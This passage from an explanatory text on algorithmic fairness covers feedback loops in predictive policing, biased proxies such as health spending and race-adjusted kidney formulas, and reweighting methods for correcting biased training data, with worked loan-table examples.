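| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

The city figures depend on a strong assumption about the people the police did not stop. Nobody recorded how those people were behaving, so Kallus and Zhou assumed that they resembled the people stopped in the same precinct and racial group. Officers presumably stopped people partly because they looked suspicious, so the true percentages could be quite different. The calculation is therefore better evidence that rates can be equal in the records but unequal in the city than it is of the size of the gap.

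### Police patrols and feedback loops

Police records, which also show feature-definition bias, are selective because officers mostly discover crime where they patrol. When police use a program trained on those records to decide where to patrol next, its forecasts influence its future training data.

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimated drug use. Lum and Isaac estimated where drug users lived from a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. They then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a maker of predictive policing software. If police had followed its predictions, they would have targeted Black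 residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

Next they simulated feedback by increasing the recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent officers, then feeding the new records back in. Over the simulated year, predicted crime became more and more concentrated in the places the algorithm had already targeted.

Critics objected that people do not always take drugs at home and that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, a human rights research group. She argued that most drug use happens indoors, that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing, and that the feedback result does not depend on the estimates of drug use. She is right about the last point, but the result does depend on the assumption that extra patrols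 find extra crime, and the researchers chose the 20% figure themselves. The Markup (2021) also notes that the researchers did not use PredPol's actual predictions, and that independent tests are rare because companies have not released their raw data.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a mathematical model to explain why such a loop can run away. An urn contains balls that represent crime records, with one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day the police draw a ball, which represents a forecast based on those records, then put it back and patrol the neighbourhood of that colour. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

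Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in the first neighbourhood and an 11% chance in the second, and the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour. At first the second neighbourhood gets 11 of every 21 new balls, or about 52%, which is its correct share. But the new balls bring it more patrols, and by the time it has 60% of the balls, it gets about 62% of the new ones. Its share of the new balls is always larger than its share of those already in the urn, so in the long run the police patrol only the second neighbourhood. If the two crime rates are equal, a neighbourhood that begins with 60% of the balls gets, on average, 60% of the new ones, so nothing corrects the initial imbalance.

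Ensign and colleagues ran the model with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. The area with the most recorded drug incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen area had 7, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. The first area should have received 61% of patrols, but the model eventually sent every patrol there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced this error but did not eliminate it.

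The loop stopped when the researchers discarded more of the discovered crimes from the area that police visited more often. This correction assumes that patrols discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is. Lum and Isaac doubt that residents report crime proportionally, since trust in the police varies between communities, and Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might then fail. Both sets of results come from simulations, so they show that runaway feedback can happen, but not how often it happens in real police departments.

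Lending can produce a different kind of loop. A lender that follows the rule from the loan table stops lending to Group B, so it gets no new repayment records for the group. The recorded share of good risks stays at 30%, no matter how many people in Group B would now repay.

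## Feature definition: what is measured and what it stands for

A dataset can include every applicant, with no wrong entries, and still mislead, because somebody had to decide what each column would record. A lender wants to know applicants' creditworthiness, which nobody can observe directly, so it has to use an observable proxy, such as whether a person paid an earlier loan on time.

### From a construct to a column

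Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, draw on the social sciences to distinguish two sets of assumptions that people make when they turn a construct into a column of data. The first is about how the construct relates to the proxy chosen to represent it. A developer who uses income to represent social and economic status assumes that people with equal incomes have equal status, which is wrong for a wealthy artist who earns little. The second is about how closely the recorded figure matches the proxy. For example, men and women both exaggerate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more, so the error depends on sex.

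Such assumptions are easy to miss. Jacobs and Wallach describe the UK's Universal Credit benefits system, which calculated monthly income over a period that began when a person made a claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result, even though both payments were recorded correctly.

Suresh and Guttag list three ways a proxy can go wrong. It may capture only part of the construct, as when a college judges students' success by their grades and ignores other signs of it, which may be more common in some groups. People may also measure it differently in different groups. For example, a company that watches one factory more closely than the others will record more mistakes there, even if all the workers are equally careful. Finally, the same method may be less accurate for one group. Developers often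 treat a diagnosis as proof that a patient has a disease and its absence as proof of health, but doctors miss some conditions more often in some groups, particularly when they have to judge how much pain a patient is in.

Jacobs and Wallach recommend testing a proxy before using it. One test is to repeat the measurement. A New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, and the teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Another test is to compare the proxy with other measures of the same construct, but agreement means little if they share a fault. COMPAS, a risk score for US criminal defendants, counts a person as reoffending if police arrest them again within two years. It would probably agree with other scores that rely on arrests, even though all of them miss crimes that never led to an arrest.

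### Late fees as a sign of bad risk

In another version of the loan table, all 1,000 people received loans, and 60% of each group repaid in full. The lender defined a good risk as someone who had never been charged a late fee. Branches charged the fee once a payment was 15 days late in Group A's neighbourhoods, or 3 days late in Group B's. Half of the people who repaid had at some point been between 3 and 14 days late.

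| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, never more than 2 days late | 180 | 120 |
| Repaid, at some point 3–14 days late | 180 | 120 |
| Did not repay | 240 | 160 |
| Recorded as good risks | 360 of 600 (60%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

The two groups behaved the same way, but the file is identical to the one prejudiced loan officers would have produced. In this case nobody judged anybody, and every label is true because each person marked as a bad risk did incur a fee, so an auditor who checked the file for mistakes would find none.

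If the lender kept the payment dates, it could apply one rule to everybody. With a 15-day rule, 60% of each group would count as good risks, and with a 3-day rule, 30% would. Either rule closes the gap between the groups, but a program that knew only each person's group would approve everyone under the 15-day rule and nobody under the 3-day rule. Measuring everyone the same way therefore doesn't settle which definition to use. Here the 15-day rule is better because it picks out exactly the people who repaid.

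### Health spending and health need

The health-spending proxy described earlier comes from American hospitals. Many run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, and use commercial software to decide who should get it. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such software to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the next year. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

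The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. Their costs over the next year were similar. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But the Black patients were sicker. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Counts of diagnosed conditions might be unreliable, but blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

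Both results can be true because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient's care cost $1,801 less a year. Less of that money went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. A more accurate forecast of spending would not have corrected the bias, because the spending itself was unequal.

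To find out how much the choice of label mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, each with a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| Label | Share who were Black | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
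| Spending on emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The resulting model was worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, which is what one would want if the programme exists to help the sick. (Illness is still a proxy for the benefit a patient would get from extra care, and the sickest patients may not always benefit most.)

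The paper also gives a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. The simulation shows roughly how unequal the selection was, but none of the new labels produced nearly as large an increase. Doctors also corrected little of the inequality. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

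When Obermeyer and colleagues told the manufacturer about their findings, it repeated the analysis on its own records of 3,695,943 patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tested a label that combined health with cost, keeping the same patients, features and training method, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. The researchers hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the product. After the study appeared, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group to show that the software, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

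### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Features can be misleading too. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove that if the label is a proxy, adding a feature can improve predictions of the proxy while making predictions of the true outcome worse. Developers therefore take a risk when they give a program every feature they have, as they often do on the theory that the useless ones will have no effect.

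Suppose 200 people who have each paid one late fee take out a new loan, half of them at strict branches that charge the fee after 3 days and half at lenient branches that wait 15 days. The people at lenient branches must have been at least 15 days late before, so as a group they are worse risks.

| People with one past late fee | Strict branches | Lenient branches |
|---|---|---|
| Repay the new loan | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
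| Incur a fee on the new loan | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

A program that predicts fees and uses the branch as an input will put the risk at 70% for people at strict branches and 60% for people at lenient ones. It therefore rates people at strict branches as riskier, even though they are better payers. Without the branch, it would give everyone a risk of 65%, which is a worse forecast of fees but a better guide to repayment.

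Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' own example is about crime. Of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, but may be more likely to be arrested again. If neighbourhood has little effect on offending, a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for offences should leave it out. More generally, developers should drop a feature if, among people who are alike in every other recorded respect, it is linked to the proxy in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. (The proof of this rule assumes that the prediction changes in a straight line with the feature.)

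A developer can use the data to check how a feature relates to the proxy. Its relation to the true outcome is harder to check because the true outcome is usually missing, so the developer must rely on knowing how the data were produced. The usual advice to include every available feature still holds when the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random error.

### Race in a kidney formula

Some features are calculated with formulas that contain their own assumptions. Doctors rarely measure directly how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood, because the test is complicated and expensive. They usually estimate it from the patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood. For about two decades, the formulas commonly used in the United States also raised the estimate for Black patients, one of them by about 16%. The adjustment came from some studies with few Black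 participants and a false theory about creatinine levels, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

This mattered to people who needed a transplant, because patients not yet on dialysis could start to build up waiting time only when their estimated kidney function fell to 20 (in millilitres per minute, scaled for body size). A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the race adjustment got nearly 21 with it, and could not start building up waiting time until their kidneys got worse.

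Removing race from the formula does not make it accurate. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) found that formulas with a race adjustment tended to overstate Black patients' kidney function. But with the adjustment removed, one of those formulas understated kidney function by an average of 12.3 in 37 Black people who had offered to donate a kidney. In 2021 a panel of kidney specialists recommended a new creatinine formula, refitted without race. In its developers' tests, the new formula understated Black patients' kidney function by a median of 3.6 and overstated other patients' by 3.9.

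Yan and colleagues found that formulas using cystatin C, a protein in the blood, instead of creatinine had an average error of 0.5 for Black patients and 0.1 for others, although these figures came from few comparisons. Race had been a crude substitute for unmeasured factors that affect creatinine. Measuring cystatin C, which is less sensitive to those factors, reduced the error in both groups.

In January 2023 the US transplant network began requiring hospitals to review old records and give Black patients credit for the waiting time they had lost. By June 2025, 21,119 people had gained a median of 1.7 years of credit, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026). The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, while the rate for everyone else did not change significantly. Both rates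 then declined slowly at the same pace. A comparison over time can't rule out every other cause, but the policy is the most likely explanation because the rise occurred only among the people it covered.

### A lender that causes the defaults it predicts

Whether a person repays depends partly on the terms of the loan, so even a label that records repayment accurately can mislead. Fawkes and colleagues describe a bank that checks its approval model for fairness but sets interest rates with an older model whose inputs include applicants' addresses. The approval model can then learn from defaults that the bank's rates helped to cause. They call such decisions extra-classificatory policies and found signs of them in 85% of the data sets they examined.

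This could also have produced the loan table. A three-year loan of $10,000 has a monthly payment of about $313 at 8% interest and $372 at 20%. Suppose that in both groups 60% of people can afford $313 a month and 30% can afford $372. If the lender charges Group A 8% and Group B 20%, 360 of the 600 people in Group A repay but only 120 of the 400 in Group B.

All the labels are correct, and repayment is what the lender wants to predict. But the file records only how Group B repays at 20%, and a program that has each person's group but not their interest rate will attribute the defaults to the group. The lender may then reject people in Group B, or use their defaults to justify the high rate, although 240 of them would have repaid at 8%. It could have discovered this if it had charged some people in Group B 8% and recorded each person's rate.

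### Why weights cannot restore what nobody recorded

Reweighting has a limited ability to correct a faulty proxy because it leaves the features and labels unchanged. Suppose the lender kept only the fees in the late-fee history, not the payment dates, but also knows whether each person's wages arrive before or after the loan payment is due. In Group B, the 120 people who repaid but were sometimes a few days late all received their wages after the due date. Of the 160 who did not repay, half received their wages before it and half after.

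The lender suspects that Group B's true share of good risks is 60%, so it gives each of the group's good-risk rows a weight of 3.5.

| Group B | Actually repaid | Good risks in the file | Good risks after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages arrive before payment is due | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 420 of 500 (84%) |
| Wages arrive after payment is due | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0 of 200 (0%) | 0 of 200 (0%) |
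| All | 240 of 400 (60%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 420 of 700 (60%) |

Group B's overall share is now correct, but the program makes the same decisions about the group as before. It approves people whose wages arrive early and rejects those whose wages arrive late, although both are equally likely to repay. No other weights would fix this, because the file has no good-risk rows for people with late wages. Giving their rows a weight of zero would leave the program with no evidence about them.

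A better way of calculating the weights would not help either. If everyone in Group B with late wages really did default at a second lender, its file would be identical to the first lender's. Any method that used only the file would give both lenders the same weights, even though the first should approve those people and the second should reject them. The first lender needs the payment dates to correct its labels.

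The kidney correction depended on old records in the same way. Hospitals needed a patient's earlier creatinine results to recalculate the estimates without the race adjustment and work out when the patient should have qualified. At one transplant centre, 104 of 274 eligible Black patients lacked the necessary laboratory records, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. Nationally, fewer than a third of Black candidates received any credit, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The study's lead researcher thought that some hospitals might have lacked the resources to search for old results, and that some patients might have had none because nobody diagnosed their kidney disease until their kidneys had failed.

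## The case for reweighting the training data

A lender that distrusts its training data can rarely reconsider old applications or recover payment dates it never recorded, but it can always change how much each record counts. Reweighting can't supply missing facts, as the late-fee example showed. But its defenders think many datasets have the right kinds of records in the wrong proportions, which is a simpler problem.

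In weighted training, the program multiplies the error on each record by that record's weight before adding up the errors, so the lender can usually keep its existing software. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, note that most learning methods, including decision trees, logistic regression and support vector machines, accept weights directly. For a method that doesn't, the lender can create a new training file by randomly drawing records from the old one, giving records with higher weights a greater chance of being drawn.

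Reweighting also leaves every feature and label unchanged, so an auditor can still check the data against its sources. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, devised the best-known weighting scheme and called changing labels "rather intrusive". Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, added that the law may forbid changing labels or features because it could count as training on falsified data. A court might not distinguish the two methods so sharply, since weights can have the same effect on the totals as changed labels.

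Reweighting also has the advantage that the lender needs to know people's group only during training. Kamiran and Calders think it contradictory for a finished rule to use group membership when the aim is to stop decisions from depending on it. The lender doesn't need a theory of why Group B has fewer good marks either, because it can calculate the weights from counts.

### Reweighing the loan table

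Kamiran and Calders's scheme, which they spell Reweighing, starts from how common each combination of group and label would be if the two were independent. In the loan table 60% of applicants belong to Group A and 48% of all applicants are good risks. If group and label were independent, 0.60 × 0.48 = 28.8% of applicants would be good risks from Group A. The actual figure is 36%, so each of those records gets a weight of 28.8 ÷ 36 = 0.8. The general formula is:

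weight = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group and label)

| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, good risk | 360 | 0.8 | 288 |
| Group A, bad risk | 240 | 1.3 | 312 |
| Group B, good risk | 120 | 1.6 | 192 |
| Group B, bad risk | 280 | 0.743 | 208 |

After reweighting, good risks make up 48% of each group (288 of 600 in Group A and 192 of 400 in Group B), and their overall share is still 48%. Kamiran and Calders wanted to keep the overall share unchanged because a bank may have only a limited number of loans to give. To reach the same totals by changing labels, the lender would have to switch 72 labels in Group B from bad to good and 72 in Group A from good to bad.

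The weights can also stop another feature from acting as a proxy for group. When 90% of Group A and 20% of Group B lived in the north of the city, deleting the group column still left a 70-point gap between the groups' approval rates. After Reweighing, good risks make up 48% of the weighted records in both halves of the city, so the program can no longer predict the label from address.

This works because address was unrelated to the label within each group. But the two score bands from the earlier example do predict repayment within each group, and most of Group A is in the high band. If the lender trains on the bands without the group column, Reweighing leaves the share of good risks at 68% in the high band and 32% in the low one. With a cut-off of one half, the lender still approves 70% of Group A and 10% of Group B, as it would have without weights. Equal base rates in the training data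 therefore don't guarantee equal approval rates.

The results of Kamiran and Calders's own experiments were also mixed. They trained a decision tree on US census records for 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of men predicted to earn that much was 16.5 percentage points higher than the share of women, and deleting the sex column did not reduce the gap. Reweighing narrowed the gap and kept accuracy high, but two other methods in the same paper offered better trade-offs. One changed the labels of borderline cases. The other duplicated some borderline records and dropped others, which cut the gap to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%.

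Reweighing is still in use. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) tests it on models that predict which patients will stay in treatment for opioid addiction. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) compares it with three other ways of altering training data. Reweighing reduced the gaps in base rates in three data sets from 19.5, 13.5 and 7.5 points to zero without changing any labels. One of the other methods relabelled all 300 bad credit risks in a German data set as good.

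Those zeros follow from the formula, so they are not evidence about a trained model's predictions. Oldfield and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on the census income data, and most of the gaps between groups were smaller after Reweighing, with little loss of accuracy. That is more useful evidence, though it comes from one model and one data set.

### Weights for people missing from the file

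Reweighing uses only the file, but to correct for people missing from it, the lender also has to know how likely each kind of applicant was to be included. It then weights each record by the inverse of that probability, a method called inverse-probability weighting. If one kind of applicant had a one-in-four chance of inclusion, each record of that kind stands for four people.

Suppose 700 people in Group B applied, and a rival that advertises only in the north took 300 of the northern applicants. The lender has a count of all 700 applications by address, but labels only for the 400 applicants who stayed.

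| Group B | Applied | In the file | Good risks in the file | Weight | Good risks after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 100 | 60 | 4 | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| South | 300 | 300 | 60 | 1 | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| All | 700 | 400 | 120 (30%) | | 300 of 700 (43%) |

The unweighted file matches the loan table, but weighting raises Group B's share of good risks from 30% to 43%. Cortes and colleagues derive the method from Bayes' rule. The share of the file made up of a given kind of record equals its share of the population times P(included | this kind) ÷ P(included). Dividing by that ratio restores the population share. Since P(included) is the same for everyone, the lender can leave it out, as the table does.

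Reweighting works only if two conditions hold. The first is that selection depends only on recorded facts (the missing-at-random condition). If it fails, weighting can make the estimate worse. For example, if all 300 people who left would have defaulted, the true share would be 17%, which is further from the weighted 43% than from the original 30%.

The second condition is that everyone had some chance of inclusion. If the rival had taken all 400 northerners, the file would contain nobody from the north, and no weight could represent them.

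*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on the records that drug researchers use to train safety models, points out that a strict exclusion rule can meet the first condition but fail the second. A lender that has always rejected everyone with a credit score below 600 meets the first, because it chose applicants on a recorded fact. But it has no repayment records for anyone below 600, so it fails the second and needs outside evidence or further assumptions to predict whether those people would repay.

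When both conditions hold, the same weights can also correct fairness checks that selection has distorted. *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) applies the weights to both the training error and the measured gap between groups, and proves that a classifier that is fair on the weighted data is then fair in the whole population.

UK Biobank, a health database of about half a million volunteers, is a good real-world test of reweighting because the census describes the people who did not join. Its organisers invited 9.2 million people, and only 5.5% took part. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (2024), van Alten, Domingue and colleagues estimated each volunteer's chance of joining from ten characteristics also recorded in the census, such as age, education and home ownership. Before weighting, 4.4% of volunteers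 reported poor health, compared with 9.3% of the matching census population. Weighting raised the volunteers' figure to 8.5%.

The weights also removed an average of 87% of the bias in the relationships between pairs of these facts. This was an easy test, because the researchers had used the same facts to calculate the weights. When they recalculated the weights without the two facts in each pair, the reduction was 69%. That is still a large improvement, and it is probably a better guide to how well the weights work for facts that the census doesn't record.

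Reweighting reduces precision, because a few heavily weighted records can dominate the result. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. For the lender's 400 records this gives 700² ÷ 1,900, or about 258, so the weighted file is about as informative as 258 evenly sampled records. Weighting reduced UK Biobank's effective sample size to 32% of the original. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) warns that errors can become too large when selection is severe.

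Lenders have to estimate the weights, which adds another source of error. Cortes and colleagues prove that for some learning methods a small error in the weights can do only limited harm. But their result compares estimated weights with perfect ones, which exist only if everyone had a chance of being included in the training data.

### Weights for prejudiced labels

Jiang and Nachum make the bolder claim that reweighting can make training on biased labels equivalent to training on the true ones. They suppose that each applicant has a true probability of a good label and that these probabilities satisfy some chosen fairness measure, such as demographic parity. A biased person or process then distorts them. The key assumption is that the distorted probabilities stay as close to the true ones as their degree of unfairness allows, with closeness measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard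 way to compare probability distributions. Jiang and Nachum have in mind somebody who tries to label people accurately but has a prejudice, perhaps an unconscious one.

For demographic parity, it follows that the bias multiplies the odds of a good label by the same factor for everyone in a group. Odds are the chance of a good label divided by the chance of a bad one. Suitable weights can reverse a constant factor like this.

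In the loan table's prejudiced history, Group A's labels are correct. Group B's recorded odds of a good mark are 120 to 280, but its true odds are 240 to 160, which is 3.5 times as high. A good mark in Group B should therefore count 3.5 times as much as a bad one. Jiang and Nachum scale the two weights to add up to 1, so in Group B a good mark gets a weight of 0.778 and a bad mark gets 0.222, while every record in Group A gets 0.5.

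| | Weighted good risks | Weighted bad risks | Total | Share of good risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 180 | 120 | 300 | 60% |
| Group B | 93.3 | 62.2 | 155.6 | 60% |

Both groups now have their true base rate, but Group B supplies only 34% of the total weight while making up 40% of the people. The theorem allows for this because weighted training is equivalent to training on true labels for a somewhat different mix of people. Jiang and Nachum also prove that with the right weights, a flexible enough model and enough data, the predictions approach the true probabilities despite the changed mix. Their bound on the error can shrink very slowly as data are added. With ten features, halving it could take about 17 million times as much data, though less if the data have a simpler structure.

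A real lender would not know the figure of 3.5, so Jiang and Nachum's algorithm looks for it by trial and error:

1. Train a model with equal weights.
2. Compare Group B's average predicted chance of a good label with the average for everyone.
3. If Group B's is lower, raise the weight of its good marks relative to its bad ones, by more if the gap is larger.
4. Retrain the model and repeat from step 2.

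On the loan table, the first model predicts 30% for Group B and 48% overall. The algorithm multiplies the gap, 0.18, by a chosen step size and adds the result to the logarithm of the weight ratio. With a step size of 1, a good mark in Group B then counts about 1.2 times as much as a bad one, and the next model predicts 34% for the group. The ratio keeps rising until it reaches 3.5 and the gap closes.

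The algorithm finds the true rate here only because the lender named only Group B as protected, which leaves Group A's labels unchanged. If the lender names both groups, as Jiang and Nachum did with men and women in some experiments, both groups' shares end up at about 48%. Choosing between 60% and 48% requires knowing whether the officers were too harsh on Group B, too generous to Group A, or both, and the file doesn't contain that information.

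The assumption that the true labels are fair matters even more. In the unequal-world history, only 30% of Group B would repay, but the algorithm would still stop at a ratio of 3.5 and predict that 60% would.

Even real prejudice may not multiply everyone's odds by the same factor. Suppose half of Group B has a 90% chance of repaying and the other half has a 30% chance, and loan officers wrongly record half of the applicants who would repay in each half as bad risks. The recorded shares of good risks are then 45% and 15%. Multiplying everyone's odds by about 4.2 brings the group's average back to 60%, but the model then predicts 77% for the stronger half, which is still too low, and 43% for the weaker half, which is now too high.

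Jiang and Nachum tested their method on five data sets with four fairness measures each. Of the methods they compared, theirs left the least unfairness in 15 of the 20 cases, but it sometimes raised the error rate sharply. In data on crime in US communities, the gap in positive predictions fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. Those error rates were calculated against the recorded labels, so we can't tell from them whether the method came closer to the truth.

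Jiang and Nachum tested their reweighting method on a standard set of handwritten digits after changing a random 20% of the training labels to "2". A model trained normally on these labels scored 88.2% on correctly labelled test images. Reweighting raised this to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% that a model achieved with the true labels. This shows that the method can work, but Jiang and Nachum had supplied the true share of 2s, 10%, and a lender seldom has an equivalent figure for creditworthiness.

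Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, later obtained less encouraging results when they compared Jiang and Nachum's method with their own. On a set of US medical records, the version for demographic parity lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 55.8%. On law-school data, the version for equalized odds lowered it from 71.0% to 57.4%, while the version for false positive rates hardly changed it. Researchers often get the best results from their own method, so these figures may somewhat understate how well Jiang and Nachum's performs. They still suggest that its performance varies a lot with the data and the fairness measure.

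### When the base rates really differ

The main objection to Reweighing is that it can harm a group whose higher base rate is real. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated medical predictions in which every label was correct. They created 3,000 data sets of 10,000 people for each of several combinations of group size and base rate. In the most troubling combination, a minority made up 20% of the people, and 13.5% of its members had the condition, compared with 10% of the majority.

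| Minority with the higher base rate | Without weights | With Reweighing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the minority that the model flags | 12.6% | 11.1% |
| Share of the minority's real cases that it misses | 30.7% | 36.8% |
| Gap between the groups in missed cases | 10.3 points | 2.1 points |

For every 10,000 people in the minority, the model missed about 82 more cases. About three quarters of the narrowing in the gap between groups came from these additional misses, so a developer who looked only at the gap would wrongly think the correction had worked. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, too little to reveal the problem. Ionescu and colleagues found the same pattern with six kinds of classifier, which missed between 3.9 and 6.2 points more of the minority's cases. With decision trees, Reweighing created a gap of 4.3 points between two groups that had started almost level.

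The weights themselves explain the result. Within a group, Reweighing multiplies the odds of a positive label by the ratio of the group's positive weight to its negative weight. Putting in the formula for the weights and cancelling what appears in both gives:

change in odds = overall odds ÷ the group's own odds

In logarithms, this becomes a shift that is the same for everyone in the group:

shift in log-odds = log(overall odds) − log(the group's own odds)

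Reweighing lowers the odds for a group above the overall rate and raises them for a group below it. In the loan table, the overall odds are 480 to 520, or 0.92, and Group A's are 1.5, so Reweighing multiplies the odds of everyone in Group A by 0.62 and of everyone in Group B by 2.15.

A small group suffers more because the larger group mostly determines the overall rate. In the simulations, the shift for the group with the higher base rate was −0.26 when it was the minority, −0.16 to −0.18 when the groups were of equal size, and −0.07 when it was the majority. A shift of −0.26 moves anyone with a predicted risk between 50% and about 56% below a 50% cut-off, which accounts for the extra missed cases.

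The same mechanism can help a minority. When the minority had the lower base rate, Reweighing reduced its missed cases by 11.2 points and increased the majority's by only 2.0. The explanation also depends on the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, in which the models used group membership as a feature and no other feature was related to it. Kamiran and Calders recommend leaving group membership out of the finished rule. The weights can then act only through other features, and the harm may be larger or smaller.

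Ionescu and colleagues also accept that the shift may help if a group's cases are under-recorded. Their example is depression after childbirth. Women from ethnic minorities in the United States are less likely to get screening or treatment, so their records may show a low rate even if the true rate is high. Reweighing would then raise their predicted risk, which may be the right correction.

How well the weights work for the loan table depends on its history. If the officers were prejudiced, Group B's odds should rise by a factor of 3.5, so Reweighing's factor of 2.15 corrects only part of the bias. If the table instead reflects real inequality between the groups, Group B's odds should not rise. In both cases, Group A's recorded rate of 60% is correct, and Reweighing wrongly lowers it to 48%.

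A defender could fairly reply that Kamiran and Calders designed Reweighing for demographic parity, and that anyone who wants demographic parity when base rates differ has to accept more errors of some kind. Ionescu and colleagues agree that the general trade-off is well known, but they object that developers also use Reweighing to equalise missed cases, without realising that it pushes towards equal prediction rates instead.

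### Searching for better weights

Developers can also search for weights that suit their own model and fairness measure, instead of calculating them from a formula. Several of the same researchers tried this with a genetic algorithm in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025). The algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights, keeps those that give the best combinations of accuracy and fairness, mixes and slightly alters them, and repeats for 50 generations. As in Reweighing, everyone with the same group and label gets the same weight.

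The study compared the evolved weights with Reweighing and with equal weights on eleven data sets. It measured fairness by demographic parity and by differences in the share of positive cases that the model misses. It measured predictive performance by accuracy and by how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

| Data sets (of 11) on which evolved weights beat both alternatives | Demographic parity | Missed cases |
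|---|---|---|
| With accuracy | 10 | 2 |
| With ranking | 7 | 5 |

Searching therefore helps much more reliably with demographic parity than with missed cases. Saini and colleagues suggest this is because a model can improve demographic parity without getting better at identifying the right people. In their invented example, a model accepts nobody in one group and three of the four people in another. After reweighting, it still accepts nobody in the first group and accepts only one person in the second. Accuracy stays at 67% and the gap in acceptance rates falls from 75 percentage points to 25, but nobody gains a place and two people lose theirs, including one who deserved it.

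Across the eleven data sets, Reweighing did not do significantly better than equal weights on either fairness measure. But the scoring method favoured the genetic algorithm. Saini and colleagues scored each approach on the range of trade-offs between performance and fairness that 1,000 trained models offered. The genetic algorithm tried up to 1,000 different sets of weights, while Reweighing used one fixed set, so its results varied only through the randomness of training. A fixed formula will rarely produce as wide a range of trade-offs, even if the one it offers is good.

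## The case for modelling the causes of a disparity

Reweighing gives the loan table the same weights whether prejudice, poverty or something harmless produced the gap between groups. People who favour causal debiasing consider this a serious flaw. They argue that a gap is unfair only if it has unfair causes, so a correction should remove the effects of those causes and leave the rest alone.

### One gap, two explanations

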